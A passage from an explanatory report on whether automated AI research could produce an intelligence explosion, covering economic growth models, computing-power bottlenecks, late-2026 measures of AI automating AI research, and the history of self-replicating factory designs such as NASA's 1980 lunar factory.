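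He considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Progress would begin at its human-driven exponential rate, accelerate as automation shortened the generation time, continue at a faster exponential rate, and level off as the systems approached some limit. The available hardware or training data, for example, could keep that limit far below the best possible intelligence.

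It would be hard to tell from data which path AI was on. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, many models would project that it was on course to become infinite. Ord shows that the same pattern could continue forever without capability becoming infinite. Measured returns to research are still useful evidence, but they cover only part of the path, and growth can speed up or slow down outside the measured range.

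How fast the curve rises may matter more in practice than whether it ever becomes vertical. Ord notes that if automation made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances.

### Why chip production brings in physical machines

The research equation keeps computing power fixed. Davidson and colleagues propose two further loops through which AI can also expand computing power. The table gives their rough estimates. The chance of acceleration applies once AI has fully automated the loop, and excludes human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The last column measures growth in effective computing power, which rises with both more hardware and more efficient use of it.

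| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Possible growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | 50% | about 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chip-making equipment | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make a large stock of new chips | 65% | about 10^6 times |
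| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | about 10^5 times with energy captured on Earth |

They consider the loop with the longest delay the most likely to accelerate, by the same reasoning as for the machine loop. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, production already grows exponentially, and any improvement in robot technology makes it accelerate. The software loop does not start from exponential growth, and it accelerates only if the returns to research are high enough. The percentages are judgements rather than outputs of a model. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the same figures and describes its explanations as qualitative only.

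The 80% figure also depends on robots being able to do all the work. In the central example, robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and operate the chip factories. The new chips train better AI systems and run more copies of them, and those systems design better robots. If the robots also build more robots, then the robots, factories and AI together are a self-replicating machine by the definition used here, and that machine is part of the intelligence explosion rather than a result of it.

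Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible:

- In a gradual scenario, better software and chip designs are not enough to sustain acceleration. AI progress speeds up only as robots expand chip production, starting from about the pace of 2020–2024.
- In a bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion slows down after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective computing power. Hardware then drives a slower start to the next acceleration.
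- In a rapid scenario, software gains of a millionfold or more bring technology that greatly shortens the delays in making chips and building factories, so physical expansion follows quickly.

Only the rapid scenario clearly matches the popular expectation that superhuman AI comes first and self-replicating machines follow. In the other two scenarios, AI far above human level arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

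The loops can also support one another when each is too weak alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one research field helps other fields and how economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and just 5% of research in other fields. This is not a forecast, but it suggests that a small amount of automation outside software could matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues write that researchers still need to measure whether such a loop would sustain itself once economic feedback is included.

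### Combining research with production

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models an economy in which research and production both feed back into growth. λ/β is again the returns to research, and α measures how output responds when investment expands machines and AI workers together. If α is one, doubling them doubles output. Growth is faster than exponential if λ/β + α is greater than one.

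With research returns of 0.32, their figure for the US economy, α has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the machines and AI workers would have to raise output by at least 60%. Research returns far too low to drive an explosion alone can therefore be high enough when machines also build machines.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically in almost all of the models they review, whereas automating research alone might not. This is the opposite of the usual emphasis on self-improving AI. But automated research could still make automated production arrive sooner by speeding up the development of capable robots. The intelligence explosion would then help cause the machine loop, even if most of the lasting growth came from the machines.

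A fixed supply of land or other natural resources would weaken both loops but might not stop them. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, 5% of income goes to the owners of natural resources and technology improves at a constant rate. Full automation then leads to exponential rather than accelerating growth, but at twenty times the rate of technological improvement, so if technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by about 20% a year. A resource that nothing else could even partly replace would eventually stop growth.

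### Acceleration in economic history

Some economists think that a loop of this kind already operated for most of human history. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so growth accelerated as the population rose. More people produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. Erdil and Besiroglu report that this acceleration ended when population growth slowed in richer countries. AI workers could restart it, because people could once again turn extra output into extra workers.

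The economist Robin Hanson instead describes history as a series of exponential growth modes. Hunting, farming and industry each had a fairly steady growth rate, and each new mode grew much faster than the one before. Growth therefore jumps from one steady rate to another, rather than accelerating continuously as in Kremer's account. Machines that copy themselves with fixed technology would fit this pattern, since they would raise the growth rate once and then hold it there.

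Hanson also modelled the transition to machine intelligence directly. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in his 2001 model, expensive machines at first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, but eventually do most jobs. Annual growth rises from 4.3% to about 40%, close to the rate at which he assumed computing capacity was improving, and the economy's doubling time falls from about 16 years to two.

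The historical evidence for this reasoning is limited. Data on output in the distant past are uncertain, and there have been only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, from which to predict a third. But growth rates have changed greatly before, so a century of steady growth in rich countries is weak evidence that the rate can never rise again.

### How the hardest tasks can hold back the rest

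Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the best-known economic argument against expecting automation to cause an explosion. Producing almost anything requires many different tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. As machines make the easy tasks cheap, the tasks that still need people limit total output, which economists call a Baumol effect.

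Suppose building a factory takes ten equally demanding tasks, and robots learn to do nine of them in unlimited amounts. If no task can substitute for another, all the workers move to the tenth task and do ten times as much of it. Output rises tenfold and then stops growing, however many robots are added.

If tasks can partly replace one another, the limit is higher. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output can rise by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the share of tasks that people still have to do and ρ is a negative number. The further ρ is below zero, the less easily tasks can replace one another. Output could rise a hundredfold with f = 10% and ρ = −1, but only eightfold with f = 25% and ρ = −2. In either case, the rise would happen once and would not permanently increase the growth rate.

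Automation can also continue for a long time without speeding up growth. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output can grow at a steady exponential rate. The progress of automation so far is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a coming explosion.

The argument applies to both loops. Robots that can do everything except repair unusual faults would still multiply only as fast as the supply of human repairers allowed. AI systems that can write all the code but cannot choose good experiments would still need human researchers to choose them. Cunningham and colleagues include this kind of research judgement among the things economists have yet to model.

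Erdil and Besiroglu respond that the last tasks are also the most valuable ones to automate. If the same number of tasks becomes automatable each year, growth is slow at first and then very fast, as machines take over the final bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek add that rising wages would eventually make even expensive robots profitable, as long as it is possible to build, at some price, machines that do all human work.

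These replies are convincing about what would happen if automation became complete, but they do not show when it would. Until then, the size of the possible rise depends heavily on ρ. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of −1.2 to −0.14, based on how easily capital replaces labour in today's US economy. That range may not apply to an economy in which a few human tasks limit everything else.

### Objections to explosive growth

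Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years, which is far short of the infinities in the equations. They consider nine objections and judge none likely to prevent such growth if AI can replace most human labour.

They rate five of the objections as unlikely to prevent explosive growth. One is that AI will automate tasks too slowly, perhaps because general-purpose robots are difficult to build. If output took 80 years to grow ten-thousandfold, growth would average only about 12% a year. They reply that even a slow transition would probably take no more than 30 or 40 years. Over 40 years, however, the same increase would average about 26% a year, just below their threshold, so their reply depends partly on growth being concentrated near the end of the transition.

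Another objection is that land, energy or physical capital will run short. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. The speed of construction is a more immediate concern. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, and explosive growth would require roughly twice that peak. They think AI could help to reach that rate, but their evidence is weaker than for land and energy, because no large economy has expanded its factories and equipment so quickly.

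Regulation could also slow AI down. Erdil and Besiroglu expect competition between states and the potential profits to make lasting restrictions difficult. They note that Britain tried to keep its textile and other industrial machinery from spreading abroad between the 1780s and 1840s, but smugglers took out both machines and plans. The comparison is imperfect because a government can more easily restrict a technology at home than stop foreigners from copying it.

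The other two objections in this group are that unreliable AI systems will need constant human supervision, and that official statistics will miss much of the growth. The first is another version of the bottleneck argument. If people had to supervise a quarter of all tasks and ρ were −2, the eightfold rise in output would have to happen within about eight years to average 30% a year. In reply to the second, they argue that statistical agencies would probably notice a change this large.

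They consider the remaining four objections very unlikely to prevent explosive growth:

- Research may be harder than expected, but a rapidly growing stock of AI workers could still expand production without much new technology.
- People may prefer some services from other people, but such preferences would have to cover a large part of the economy to prevent explosive growth. Even then, energy use or chip production could still grow explosively.
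- Electricity, computers and cars did not make growth accelerate, but none of them turned labour into something that investment could multiply.
- Physical laws will eventually limit production, but those limits are still several orders of magnitude away.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, if AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century. The objections to explosive growth are not independent. For example, if AI turns out to be worse at solving problems than Erdil and Besiroglu expect, automation will be slower and several of the bottlenecks will be harder to remove.

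Part of their case depends on the cost of an AI worker, which they put at about $15,000. They base this on the price of computing and an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, investing a fifth of output would be enough for explosive growth even without new technology. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used, although they expect prices to fall. The $15,000 doesn't include the robot body that an AI worker would need in a mine or factory, and they say that learning the cost of such robots could considerably change their views.

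## Whether AI research is already held back by physical supply

The growth equations for a software-only intelligence explosion include the number of automated researchers but not the experiments they would run. AI researchers test most ideas by training a model and measuring how well it performs, which takes chips and electricity. If every idea needs such a test, a million automated researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. An intelligence explosion could then get ahead of chip production only as far as better use of existing chips allowed.

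*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only whether AI can replace human thinking in research, and leaves shortages of computing power for training and experiments to later work. An intelligence explosion that meets the paper's conditions could therefore still run out of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

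### How well researchers can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by about σ%. When σ is above one, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. When σ is below one, research effort approaches a ceiling as researchers are added without more chips. The ρ that described how easily tasks replace one another is the same measure in another form, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

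For example, if chips (K) and researchers (L) have equal weight at a company, its research effort is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ). The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if the company adds researchers but no chips.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
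| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The rows differ by little more than a factor of two when the number of researchers grows tenfold, but by a factor of more than 100,000 when it grows a millionfold. Data from ordinary companies, whose workforces change far less than that, are therefore weak evidence about the late stages of an intelligence explosion.

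A ceiling on research effort also limits how much software can improve. If the returns to research, λ/β, are one, a permanent sixfold rise in research effort would eventually make software about six times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, so the whole gain would equal less than two years of ordinary progress. With a 32-fold ceiling, the gain would equal a little over three years.

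### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. In their model, if σ is above one, a software-only explosion requires only that returns to research exceed one. If σ is below one, an explosion can happen only if discoveries become easier as software improves. They find this implausible because it would mean that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

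One study used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company's staff numbers, pay, computing power and chip rental prices in one year. The equation fitted to these data was ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant, where K is computing power for research, H is staff, w is pay and r is the price of computing. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so when computing became 1% cheaper relative to pay, companies on average used about 2.6% more of it per employee. This suggests that chips and researchers can easily replace each other.

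Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay because the largest models have grown so much. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

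The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also means that research computing power adds no information once the second version controls for training computing power. The estimate then depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices, which is weak evidence for a bottleneck.

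The first version has problems too. Companies were expanding their training runs throughout the period, and probably not only because chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below one is quite possible. When they calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell to 0.89. They call these results qualitatively similar, but in their model 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold that determines whether a software-only explosion is plausible. The practical difference may be smaller than that suggests, because in the example with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 still allows research effort to rise about 300-fold.

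### The case for a weaker bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published a few months earlier, replied to critics at the research group Epoch AI. The critics had used a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. The sixfold gain calculated above roughly matches their claim.

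Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Longer-run estimates of σ also tend to be closer to one, perhaps because companies learn to organise work around whatever is abundant. Fast automated researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

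The factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them think better or faster. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If training a model of a given capability takes half the computing power, they can run twice as many. Forethought points out that progress in algorithms did not slow down over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. This counts against the objection a sceptic could raise, that only experiments near the size of the largest models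 matter.

This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power grew enormously over the same decade. Cunningham and colleagues also cite findings that training algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If the benefits of many improvements appear only in large models, small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones.

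Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Its main reason is that a ceiling below about 30 seems implausibly low, given how many ways a company could use unlimited research talent. This is a judgement, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training computing power 100,000-fold within a year.

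Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. At recent rates, three years of combined progress in software and computing power is a gain of more than a thousandfold. Their estimates therefore depend on either a much weaker bottleneck than a 32-fold ceiling or returns to research well above one.

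### How far AI had automated AI research by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but is not fully autonomous in any of it.

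According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The records and both models therefore came from Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method that other companies could follow.

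The share of tasks Claude does also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude helps with most of the other tasks too, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up is fairly cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report says that AI makes its internal research significantly faster, but that the company does not yet believe the research is twice as fast. This is again a self-assessment. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's February risk report and recommended a larger sample and finer response options for the staff surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated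 R&D" section* added that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions, and that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

OpenAI has also reported that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, in a chart reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). The increase shows that researchers are using the agents more, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from them. The agents also run on chips, some of which could otherwise run experiments.

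Tests by outsiders suggest that AI is much better at repeating research than at extending it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR set a harder task, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster, and each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 each to speed it up further, but The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions.

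Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low branches. If the comparison is right, more chips would let a company run more agents, but the agents would mostly find the same easy improvements sooner.

People are also a bottleneck. At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint because Claude produces code faster than staff can check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. More chips would not remove this constraint unless they ran an AI system that people trusted to do the checking.

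### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress would already accelerate if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also assume returns to research of one, so doubling efficiency again takes twice the research effort. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must raise it by at least 15%.

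The observed gain seems lower. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave no benefit at the start of the period, a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold gain, which Anthropic did not claim even in August, would be about 4% per point.

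The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on an assumption about returns, which comes from software efficiency and research inputs both tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. Returns would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%. A fourfold gain in productivity would pass that threshold, but a twofold gain would not.

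An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If research productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but their best estimate is that the loop is not yet strong enough for one.

### Chips, power and construction

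Ordinary industry has so far expanded computing power very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. To keep this up, companies need processors, memory chips, electric power and buildings, and a new data centre can't open until the last of these is ready.

Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. These cancellations are small compared with what companies still plan to spend.

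Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists two of the contracts. One commits Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. The other commits it to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI into 2029, with full capacity expected in December 2026.

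Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so the commitments come to about 25 years of revenue at that rate. The company is growing fast and will spread the payments over many years, but money could still run short before materials do. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the size of the wider economy as possible limits on further growth in computing power.

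Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic telling investors it will attempt this doesn't show that the loop works. The commitments also don't show how many chips research needs, since Anthropic uses chips to serve paying customers too.

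Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to stall AI progress because the trends show no sign of flattening, The Decoder reports. But those trends come from years when the supply of chips was growing rapidly, so they cannot show what would happen if that growth stopped.

Suppose λ and β are both one, software efficiency is tripling each year, and all research inputs suddenly stop growing. Efficiency would then take about 11 months to double, 22 months to double again, and 44 months to double a third time. Automated researchers would have to make up for this slowdown before they could accelerate progress.

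### Delaying an explosion or shaping it

If σ is around 0.7, physical supply would delay an intelligence explosion. Automating research would bring a burst of progress equal to less than two years at the recent pace. After that, research effort would grow only as fast as the stock of chips. With returns of one and chips still multiplying 3.3-fold a year, software would keep improving at about today's rate. A lasting acceleration would not begin until chip production sped up, as in the gradual scenario of Davidson and colleagues.

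If σ is one or more, and returns to research are high enough, a shortage of physical supply would slow everyone down but wouldn't stop the intelligence explosion. Companies with more chips would probably move faster than their rivals, because they could run more automated researchers and train larger models.

The evidence leans towards physical supply becoming an important limit late in an intelligence explosion rather than early. Algorithms kept improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, and the first tenfold increase in researchers helps almost as much with a σ of 0.83 as with a σ of one. More chips would presumably speed up research now, since companies keep buying them, but chips don't seem to be the only constraint. AI agents still contribute little to hard problems, and people still have to check their work.

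Even under a severe bottleneck, self-replicating machines would have to come before an intelligence explosion only if the explosion needed chips faster than factories with human workers could supply them, and no other way of expanding production was fast enough. Such factories already double the stock of chips every seven months. A milder shortage would still give companies a strong reason to automate chip production and construction early, perhaps while AI research still depended on people.

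## What design studies and built machines show

A company short of chips would have good reason to want factories that copy themselves, but someone would still have to work out how to build one. Mathematicians and engineers began working on this in the 1940s, long before AI could help. Their designs and prototypes give some idea of how far people can get without AI.

### A description that the machine both follows and copies

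Von Neumann's self-replicating machine carries a tape that describes its building, copying and control units. A common objection to machine reproduction, which the NASA group listed, is that no such machine could exist. If the description is part of the machine, a complete description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann solved this by having the machine use the tape twice, first following it as instructions and then copying its marks. The tape only has to describe the machine without its tape, which avoids the regress. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it before they divide. Von Neumann worked out his solution before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

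In theory, a machine could copy itself by inspecting its own parts instead of reading a tape. The part that does the inspecting cannot fully inspect itself, but Freitas describes a solution by Richard Laing, who led the NASA team on replicating systems. Laing's machines have two parts that examine and rebuild each other. A stored description is more practical, because inspection in a factory would probably mean taking working equipment apart to measure it, and the copies would reproduce any wear.

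To make his argument rigorous, von Neumann replaced the floating parts of his first model with a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first complete version of his self-copying machine in 1995, using 32 states. The machine took up 6,329 squares and its tape another 145,315, and making one copy took about 63 billion steps.

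Like a living cell, this machine copies itself without understanding anything. But its task is easier than that of a factory that starts from ore, because the grid supplies blank squares wherever the machine needs them, and the squares don't rust, jam or vary in quality.

### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed design for a self-replicating factory is still the lunar one that Freitas produced with the NASA group in 1980. It would start as a 100-ton "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Five robots would pave a disc 120 metres across by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight, while others unpacked the machinery and put up a roof of solar cells. Setup would take a year. The factory would then draw about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components a year.

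Mining robots dig soil from a pit around the factory and carry it to a chemical plant, which uses hydrofluoric acid to separate the metals. One group of machines casts and cuts the metals into parts, and another assembles the parts. Freitas and Merkle report that the team aimed for complete closure of materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily of control.

The 100-ton mass and the one-year copying time were assumptions rather than results. Freitas chose the mass partly because NASA could expect to launch it, and partly because some equipment cannot shrink much further. The acid process, for example, needs a plant of at least about a ton, and the design already had two plants of 1.25 tons each. He called his figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The team found no fundamental obstacle, but the design doesn't establish that a 100-ton factory could copy itself in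 a year.

An earlier working group had calculated how much time self-replication could save in making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. Freitas and Merkle report that a 100-ton plant that made only solar cells, at about 170 tons a year, would need 6,000 years. If the plant and each of its copies could instead build one new plant a year, there would be 8,192 plants after 13 years, and together they could make all the cells in less than one more year.

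However, a factory that spreads across flat ground becomes harder to supply as it grows. When its area has grown a thousandfold, its edge is only about 32 times as long, so about 32 times as much soil has to cross each metre of edge. The NASA group reserved wedge-shaped roads so that mining robots could still reach the interior. The factory could also send copies of the seed to fresh ground, which seems simpler.

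Parts are a harder problem. If the factory cannot make a certain bearing, it needs a machine that can, and that machine may contain other parts that the factory cannot make. Freitas pointed out that the list of parts never ends if each part requires, on average, at least one new part to make it. If the average, m, is below one, a list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 1,000/(1 − m), which is 2,000 if m is 0.5 and 100,000 if m is 0.99.

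The list must be finite, because the world's industry is finite and makes its own machines. But Freitas wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. The NASA group proposed finding the gaps one at a time, closing each with a new machine or a simpler design, and then starting again. It did not complete this process for the whole factory.

### Why the last few per cent are so expensive

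The choice of materials can lengthen the time a factory needs to copy itself from a year to several centuries. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, defines an extraction ratio as the kilograms of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of new factory. Rare elements raise this ratio. A lunar factory that used all 84 elements American industry commonly uses would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would have to process so much soil to get the rarest ones.

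The team therefore designed the factory around 18 elements. Freitas compared three lists of materials:

| List of materials | Elements | Extraction ratio for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Typical American consumption, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 |
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

All three reach more than 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14, so most of the digging is needed to close the last few per cent. Freitas concluded that it might be cheaper to import 5–10% of the factory's mass from Earth.

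Even the 18-element design had little hydrogen to spare. With an extraction ratio of 40, the factory would process 4,000 tons of soil a year, which contains only about 200 kg of hydrogen. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* allocates 95% of this to water, ammonia, acids and other chemicals, and leaves 5% for leaks and other losses. If losses were 10% instead, the factory would need 210 kg, and each copy would take about two and a half weeks longer to make unless the factory could dig faster. The soil contains even less chlorine, about 80 kg, but the process recycles enough of it that hydrogen is the only critical element.

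This scarcity is largely specific to the Moon. On Earth, hydrogen is available wherever there is water, and a factory can buy rare metals in small amounts. Factories and mines on Earth could also spread over many deposits, as industry does now. The NASA calculations therefore overstate the difficulty of getting materials for factories on Earth, which would probably be built first.

### Microchips

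Microchips are the usual example of a vitamin part, one that a self-replicating machine has to import. The NASA group considered importing them, but Freitas and Merkle point out that its main design included a 7-ton chip plant that would use about 20 kilowatts. Raw materials would not have been an obstacle, since a year's supply of soil contained about 4 kg of boron, enough for at least a ton of chips.

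Copying the chip-making equipment is the difficult part. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons and producing one chip a minute could make its own weight in chips in 24 days. But a copy of the machine also needs lenses, pumps, motors and very pure chemicals, which all require other machines to make.

The gap has widened since 1980. A single machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than 150 tonnes, which is more than NASA's whole seed, and contains over 100,000 parts from many suppliers. A replicating factory could use much older chips for simple jobs such as opening valves, but it could not run advanced AI on them. A factory that relied on AI for control would have to import modern chips, make them itself or connect to a data centre elsewhere.

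### Other designs for space and for deserts

Earlier in 1980, *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) had presented a design for a replicator that would receive no supplies. A spacecraft of about 10 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, would travel to another star and land a 443-tonne seed on the moon of a giant planet. The seed would spend 500 years building a factory, which would then produce one new spacecraft every 500 years. The design used all 84 industrial elements. Freitas based their proportions on American consumption, leaving out materials such as the carbon black in car tyres.

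Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt moved the idea to deserts on Earth in 1995. In their design, robots 10 to 30 cm long run on electrified ceramic tracks between solar cells and fixed machinery. The system uses carbon at very high temperatures to extract ten common elements from the topsoil, including iron, silicon and aluminium. They didn't fully analyse the materials the system would need, so it is hard to tell how much closure it would have.

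In 2012, Philip Metzger and colleagues at NASA proposed a lunar industry that would reach closure gradually. It would begin with machines that make only some of their own parts and that people operate from Earth. Better machines would follow until the industry supplied all its needs and ran without people. They estimated that landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years would produce 156 tonnes of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. With 41 tonnes and faster manufacturing, the industry could produce as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. That is about 250 times the equipment from about 3.4 times the cargo, so projections like these depend heavily on how fast the machines work.

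*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) combines a small start with the NASA design. It suggests launching a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it begins to copy itself.

| Design | Mass at the start | Time | Closure | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tons | One year to set up, then one year per copy | Full in materials, parts and energy | Human control optional, and small imports if needed |
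| Freitas's probe, 1980 | 443 tonnes landed | 500 years to build the factory, then 500 years per probe | Full | None |
| Metzger's lunar industry, 2012 | 12 tonnes or more, landed in stages | About 20 years to build up | Partial, rising to full | Equipment from Earth, and human control at first |

In a staged design, replication may have no clear start date. People might begin it with remote control and ordinary automation, and AI might take over their work years later.

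### What people have built so far

The machines that people have built are far simpler, and each depends on parts that were harder to make than to assemble. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks with hooks. When he shook a tray of them, a pair that had already hooked together made loose blocks hook together in the same way. Freitas notes that some early machines of this sort could be described in only about 30 bits.

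In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built robots from identical ten-centimetre cubes. Each cube could swivel along a diagonal cut, hold on to others with magnets and store the building instructions. Without human guidance, a tower of four cubes could bend over, pick up new cubes and stack them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. But people placed the new cubes, which already contained motors and computers, within its reach, and the robots drew their power from the table.

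The RepRap 3D printer, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, also in 2005, goes further in making parts. It prints plastic parts for another printer. Early models made about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner still had to buy the plastic, motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the copy by hand.

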